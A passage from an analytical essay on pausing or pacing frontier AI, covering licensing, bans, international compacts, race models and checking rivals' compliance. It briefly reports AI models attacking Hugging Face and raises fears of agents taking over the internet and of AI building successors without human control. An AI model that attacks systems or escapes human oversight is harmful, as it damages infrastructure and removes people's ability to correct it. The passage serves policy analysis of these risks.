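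Secrecy makes it easy to abuse the power. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the other. It also imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival that the president's family has invested in. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the government was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time, so even a sound decision was bound to look like revenge.

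The article still recommends that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. These safeguards would make each decision fairer, but they wouldn't make it part of a plan for the series. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models, and the June restriction had no stated effect on how many more there could be.

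### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader pacing of frontier AI development. Anthropic follows some of these voluntarily.

Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training or internally deploying a new frontier model. Evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, so they could see whether the company followed its own procedures.

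The government could also block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process" for this, to prevent secret and arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks disputes over judgement are unavoidable, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. Lifland still thinks giving the government this power would be better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. That seems right, particularly for a company whose next model would earn many times what it cost.

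The speed limit in Amodei's proposal would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. He would also block models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. If the law specified the thresholds and the evidence required, this rule would include both an exit condition and a resumption condition. He doesn't propose a limit on the total risk from all approved models.

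OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also argues that democratic processes, rather than any single lab or company, should decide the pace. Under part of the plan, which Khan (2026) describes in *Markup* as "reverse federalism", Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones. Neither California nor New York can block a model, so copying their laws would not give the federal government that power.

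Amodei would let states go further than Congress and would keep companies liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but adds that liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. This is certainly true of ruin, since a company has little reason to fear a lawsuit over a catastrophe that leaves no courts or claimants.

### A ban written into law

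Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would prohibit superintelligent AI and any system with one of the listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

A ban of this kind is an exit condition that the legislature sets in advance for everyone under its jurisdiction, so no executive has to decide at the time not to build the next model. Including precursors matters because a ban on superintelligence alone could be enforced only after somebody had built it. The precursors serve the same purpose as the warning zone in the earlier threshold example.

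The main difficulty is choosing the traits. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Self-improvement shows how this could happen. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to speed up the mathematical operations on their chips and to write code that filters data. Both uses help produce better models, and neither is alarming. A law that banned "AI that improves AI" would cover these uses as well as a model that designed its successor without human involvement.

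Supporters of a ban can reply by narrowing it. Casar has since said that a ban covering only recursive self-improvement is a priority for the next Congress. Lawmakers could go further and define the prohibited act by what people no longer do, for example by requiring named staff to understand and approve each change to a model's training. Staff might then approve changes they hadn't understood, so inspectors would have to test whether they could explain them. The definition would still be imperfect, but it would allow harmless chip software.

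An imprecise trigger matters more for a ban than for a single licence. Suppose developers would otherwise build forty more models, each with a 0.5% risk of ruin, for a total risk of 18.2%. A ban that takes effect after ten models cuts the risk to 4.9% and gives up the benefits of the other thirty. If a badly chosen trait triggers the ban after two models, the risk falls to 1%, but the world also loses eight models that the legislature meant to allow. If the trait appears only in the thirty-ninth model, the ban barely reduces the risk.

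### Drawing a line or judging each step

With licensing, legislators don't have to foresee every dangerous trait. An agency examines each model using evidence that didn't exist when the legislature voted, and can approve a system that a crude definition would have banned. But licensing relies on the discretion that caused so much trouble in June. An agency can be slow, dependent on the companies' own experts, or too friendly with the firms it licenses.

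It also assesses each model separately. If each of the forty models above had a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, the most the standard allowed, the agency would license all forty, and the total risk would be 18.2%. A risk budget would prevent this, but none of the proposals here includes one.

Repeated applications also make it more likely that a dangerous model will be approved. If reviewers have a 10% chance of missing the model's fault and each review is independent, a company that resubmits it after small changes has a 52% chance of approval within seven attempts. A licensing agency could demand stronger evidence after each refusal, an approach borrowed from alpha spending in clinical trials. It could also require the company to show that it had found and removed the cause of the refusal.

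Under a ban, a prohibited model stays prohibited however often its developer applies. But the ban restricts only the models it covers, so it would not reduce the 3.9% total risk from forty permitted models with a 0.1% risk each. Legislators can also repeal the ban, and a company that can't get a licence may find it cheaper to lobby for repeal.

The strongest objection to a ban is that people would lose the benefits of more advanced AI. Amodei expects enormous gains in medicine and in reducing poverty, and people who die while a ban lasts can't benefit from its later repeal. Supporters can answer that a ban on superintelligence would leave existing systems in use, including those that already help with medical research, and that a future legislature could lift it once researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. This answer is persuasive if superintelligence carries a substantial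 risk, but much less so for a pause on all advanced development, which would also stop useful and probably harmless models.

Licensing can delay benefits too, though the delays so far have been short. GPT-5.6 waited 12 days for approval. The burden could be heavier for small companies, and Desai warns that expensive audits might exclude them. A threshold for computing power or revenue, like California's, would exempt most of them. It would need regular revision, because small companies will eventually afford the methods that only the largest can use today.

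Prohibition and licensing work best together. A legislature could prohibit the few things that nobody should do with present knowledge, such as letting models build their successors without human control, and license frontier models that stay within those limits. It would need to publish a test for lifting the prohibition. Otherwise companies could get it lifted only through politics, and the public could not tell whether a repeal resulted from careful judgment or lobbying.

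### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. A statement from the Prime Minister's Office, "We need to draw a line in the sand", sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

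"Always keep control" could become an exit condition, but governments would have to agree on how to tell when control was being lost. They might treat it as lost when a developer could no longer stop its models within a stated time, or when no person had reviewed the changes one model made to the next. Without such a test, a government could sign the compact and still approve every model its companies built.

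Disclosure may be the more useful part of the plan at first. If every country reported incidents by a common definition, observers could finally tell whether serious failures were becoming rarer across the industry. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, so for now the plan doesn't bind developers anywhere.

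## Stopping when others continue

If one developer decides that its next step isn't worth the risk, its rivals may still take theirs. The developer that stopped then loses customers and influence, and the world still faces most of the danger. Competition can therefore lead companies to keep taking steps that they would all prefer nobody took.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two equally matched developers are each deciding whether to take one more step. If both stop, each values its prospects at 100. If only one continues and nothing goes wrong, its prospects rise to 120 and its rival's fall to 80. If both continue safely, both stay at 100. Each step carries an independent risk of ruin, which would leave both developers with nothing.

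The table gives one developer's expected value from continuing and from stopping.

| Risk per step | If the rival stops | If the rival continues | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Continue 114, stop 100 | Continue 90.3, stop 76 | Continue either way |
| 18% | Continue 98.4, stop 100 | Continue 67.2, stop 65.6 | Do what the rival does |
| 25% | Continue 90, stop 100 | Continue 56.3, stop 60 | Stop either way |

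At a 5% risk, each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get 90.3, when both would have got 100 by stopping together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though neither developer has misjudged the risk. Over ten such rounds the cumulative risk is 64%, yet in each round a developer would have done worse by stopping alone.

At a 25% risk, a developer does better by stopping even if its rival continues. The rival's step is still dangerous, but adding a second 25% risk would hurt the developer more than falling behind would. In this example, a developer should stop alone once its own step carries a risk above 20%. That limit is appallingly high because falling behind means losing 20 points. If the loss were only 4 points, the limit would be 4%, so an agreement to share profits with whoever loses the race could make companies more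 willing to stop.

For stopping alone to reduce the danger, the risks from the two developers' models also have to be at least partly independent. If both models would fail for the same reason, the rival exposes everyone to the whole danger by continuing, and the developer that stops only gives up its position.

The race in this example creates no value, since the two developers' prospects add up to 200 whoever leads. Real models do bring benefits that can justify some risk, but a company's gain from taking a rival's customers is not a benefit to the world.

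### Racing to the precipice

Developers can also get ahead by taking fewer safety precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a single race in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

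A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ times that amount, and winning is worth se more than losing. But if it would have won anyway, the lower safety only adds danger. The teams stop cutting corners when the two effects balance:

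se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The next table uses the model's formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2, which means that the gap between the most and least capable possible teams matters twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
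| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk here because each team becomes less likely to win without taking chances. Reducing enmity lowers the risk considerably. With five teams that know nothing, halving enmity (e) cuts it from 60% to 20%.

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so close races are the most dangerous.

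There are exceptions. More teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. At µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

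Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also doesn't let any team decide to stop. It assumes that there is one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster, which leaves out the risk that builds up when several companies release AI systems side by side.

The model covers information about capability, but not about whether a rival is keeping an agreement, so it does not show that companies should keep everything secret. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust such agreements need.

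### Acceptable risk as a common resource

Five developers can each keep to a 1% annual risk of ruin and still together impose a risk of 4.9% a year, or 39.5% over ten years, if their risks are independent.

AI developers face a problem similar to that of fishing boats sharing a lake, where each boat's owner keeps the whole catch but everyone bears the loss when the fish run out. Each AI step uses up some of the total risk a society is willing to accept, while the developer keeps the profit. If one of the five developers stops, the yearly risk falls from 4.9% to 3.9%. Its rivals benefit from that reduction as much as it does, and they may also gain its customers. If two new developers then enter, the risk rises to 5.9%.

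A shared limit on risk could even speed up the race if nobody divided it among the companies. With a limit of 1% a year and a risk of 0.1% per release, about ten releases would use up the allowance. A company that tested for an extra three months might find that its rivals had already used it up, so every company would want to release early in the year. The Mars planners avoided this by giving each spacefaring nation its own share.

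If a shared flaw were the common cause of failure, so that either all five developers' models would fail or none would, the total risk could be as low as 1%. This should not reassure the developers, because the risk would then stay the same even if four of them stopped.

### Can stopping alone raise the total risk?

Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development in June 2026 and warned that a unilateral slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Anthropic had given a similar reason in February for dropping its own commitment to pause.

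When one developer stops, the total risk rises only if stopping makes another developer more dangerous. If a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 3% chance, the total risk is just under 4%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3%. For the total to end up higher than before, stopping would have to increase the careless developer's risk by about a third, to roughly 4%.

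A careful company's decision to stop could increase the danger in several ways. Investors and researchers might move to a careless company and help it build stronger models sooner. The careful company might otherwise have used its models to defend people against dangerous ones. Nearly all the danger might also come from whichever company first reaches some critical capability, so it would matter a great deal which company is ahead.

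The effect of a team's withdrawal depends on which teams remain. Suppose three teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues have publicly known capabilities of 1.8, 1.2 and 1.1, and an enmity of 1. The leader is 0.6 ahead, so the risk of disaster is 40%. If it withdraws, the new leader is only 0.1 ahead and the risk rises to 90%. But if the third team's capability is 0.3 instead of 1.1, the leader's withdrawal cuts the risk to 10%, because the new leader is 0.9 ahead and has little reason to hurry.

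A leading company can also make its rivals more dangerous by staying in the race. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example encourages other companies both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence. He adds that Anthropic could set that example from second place, and Amodei concedes that this works to some extent, though less powerfully. If so, a company could give up part of its lead and keep much of its good influence.

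Any company can argue that it should stay in the race because it is more careful than its rivals, and five companies can each believe this about themselves. A company that relies on this argument should at least say which rivals would become more dangerous if it stopped, and why that added danger would outweigh the risk it would remove by stopping.

### "We will stop if the others do"

A conditional commitment is a promise to stop if others stop too. In the two-developer game, such a promise is easy to believe when the risk is 18%, because each developer prefers to stop if the other does. It is harder to believe when the risk is 5%, because a developer that breaks its promise and continues gets 114 instead of 100.

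But if the honest developer would resume as soon as it saw the other continue, cheating would only restart the race. The other developer would get 100 from a joint stop and 90.3 from a joint race, so it should stop. If it could work in secret until it was ahead, it would get 114 by cheating, so it should cheat. Whether the agreement holds therefore depends on how far a cheater can get before anyone notices.

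Conditional promises can also produce a standoff, in which every company sincerely promises to stop if another does, but none stops first. Agreeing to stop on the same date would solve this. So would having one company stop first and resume if nobody follows.

Irving (2026) recommends the second approach in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A leading company would halt its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, then work with other companies and countries on a shared definition. Its staff would move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs, and training would resume if others didn't pause.

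A trial of this kind can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Suppose the company loses 2 points by trying. At a 5% risk, a joint stop is worth 9.8 points more to the company than a joint race, so the trial is worthwhile if there is more than about a 20% chance that the rival will follow. At an 18% risk, a 6% chance is enough.

Irving was answering Scott Alexander, who had criticised campaigners for urging companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause and objects to making unilateral stops the main or only demand. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

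Irving argues that it isn't easier to get a company to promise a conditional pause than an unconditional one, even though the company gives up less. The company would later have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do. This seems right. For example, if a rival delays its next pretraining run but keeps improving its current models, it is unclear whether it has stopped. A conditional commitment therefore has to define what counts as a rival stopping as precisely as it defines the company's own pause.

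### Checking that rivals have stopped

A frontier training run needs so much computing power that the building housing it is hard to hide, though it is much easier to hide what the chips inside are doing. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, AI's reliance on massive infrastructure complicates any attempt to monitor or enforce a slowdown. Inspectors may have even less to find when developers research more efficient training methods, because some of that research needs only small experiments.

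Imperfect inspections can still catch most long secret training runs. If inspectors have a 30% chance of finding a run each month, and each month is independent, a six-month run has only a 12% chance of going undetected. A one-month run would go undetected 70% of the time.

Mistaken accusations could also end an agreement. If inspectors have a 1% chance each month of wrongly accusing each of five honest companies, there is a 45% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. An agreement that collapsed at the first alarm would probably not last long. It would be better if an alarm triggered a closer inspection, with a deadline, before anyone resumed training.

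### Anthropic's call for a way to stop

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, explains why the company wanted such a system. By May, its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, and Anthropic thought AI might become able to design its own successors before most institutions were ready, which could make it harder for people to keep control.

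Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. Its condition was that several well-resourced developers near the frontier, in more than one country, "agree to stop under the same conditions" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). This conditional commitment leaves out important details: which developers must agree, what the conditions are, and on what date Anthropic would stop if the others agreed.

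SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company's research institute would help build the missing systems that a credible pause would need and would discuss with policymakers and researchers how to verify one.

In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai questioned the timing of Anthropic's call for a pause, noting that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, only days earlier. A company can have a commercial motive and still be right about the danger, but rivals who suspect the motive will want inspections before they agree to anything.

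In July, employees of several frontier companies made a related request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not specify when anyone should use it.

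### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

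His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

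Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and has since begun working with such evaluators. This is a sensible start because the later agreements would depend on somebody being able to see what happens inside the companies. Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The second step would need government support because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult.

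Even if every government joined, his plan would slow the releases and probably make them safer, but it sets no point at which they would end.

### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI's statement of November 30 comes closer to describing such a point. In it, Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

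OpenAI argues that the rules have to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". A shared limit would address the prisoner's dilemma because no company could gain a lead by exceeding it.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Companies can calculate perplexity cheaply, but it may miss many important capabilities, since further training can make a model far better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Companies would also have a reason to make a model's score look worse than it was, so an outside body would have to run the test.

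The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But Constantin notes that the statement doesn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Until companies settle those points, each can support the proposal and continue as before.

### The dispute over a pause and China

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries would then negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to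 stay ahead. Meanwhile, the United States would try to slow China down.

Much of the disagreement is about how long a slowdown would need to last. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. American companies may be able to slow down enough without losing their lead if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, they probably need a deal with China however carefully they work.

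Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, but he would keep restricting its access to advanced chips. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that in September Chinese critics dismissed the American proposals as a "Cold War tactic". Their suspicion is understandable because a joint stop would preserve the American lead.

In the earlier game, suppose stopping would fix the leader's prospects at 120 and the follower's at 80, but the follower believes it could still catch up if both continued. At a 5% risk, the follower should refuse to stop, because continuing is worth 90.3 to it. At 18%, continuing is worth only 67.2, so the follower should accept even an unequal stop. Convincing China that the danger is real may therefore matter as much as working out how to inspect data centres. An American pause would be more convincing than a warning from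 companies that are still racing.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 when the driver needs to stop, but after reading about the 14-day waiting period, he decided that 85 would have been fairer. The comparison is a good one if nobody can see the edge, but slowing down does help if the driver uses the time to find the edge and stops before it.

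### Could a halt last too long?

Some people oppose even a joint halt because they fear it would never end. wolajacy expects a pause to cause an AI winter, in which only long-term improvements in computer chips would drive progress. Superintelligence might then never arrive, and everyone alive today would eventually die without its benefits.

Katja Grace thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with the stakes of regulating it too little. She compares people who worry that a halt would never end to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

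Rivalry is another reason to side with Grace, because a joint halt can end as soon as one party leaves. If each of five parties has an independent 10% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all five remain after five years is about 7%. A permanent international authority might make a halt more durable, and would then need a clear condition for resuming development. But for an agreement between competitors who each want to be first, ending too early seems a much greater danger than lasting too long.
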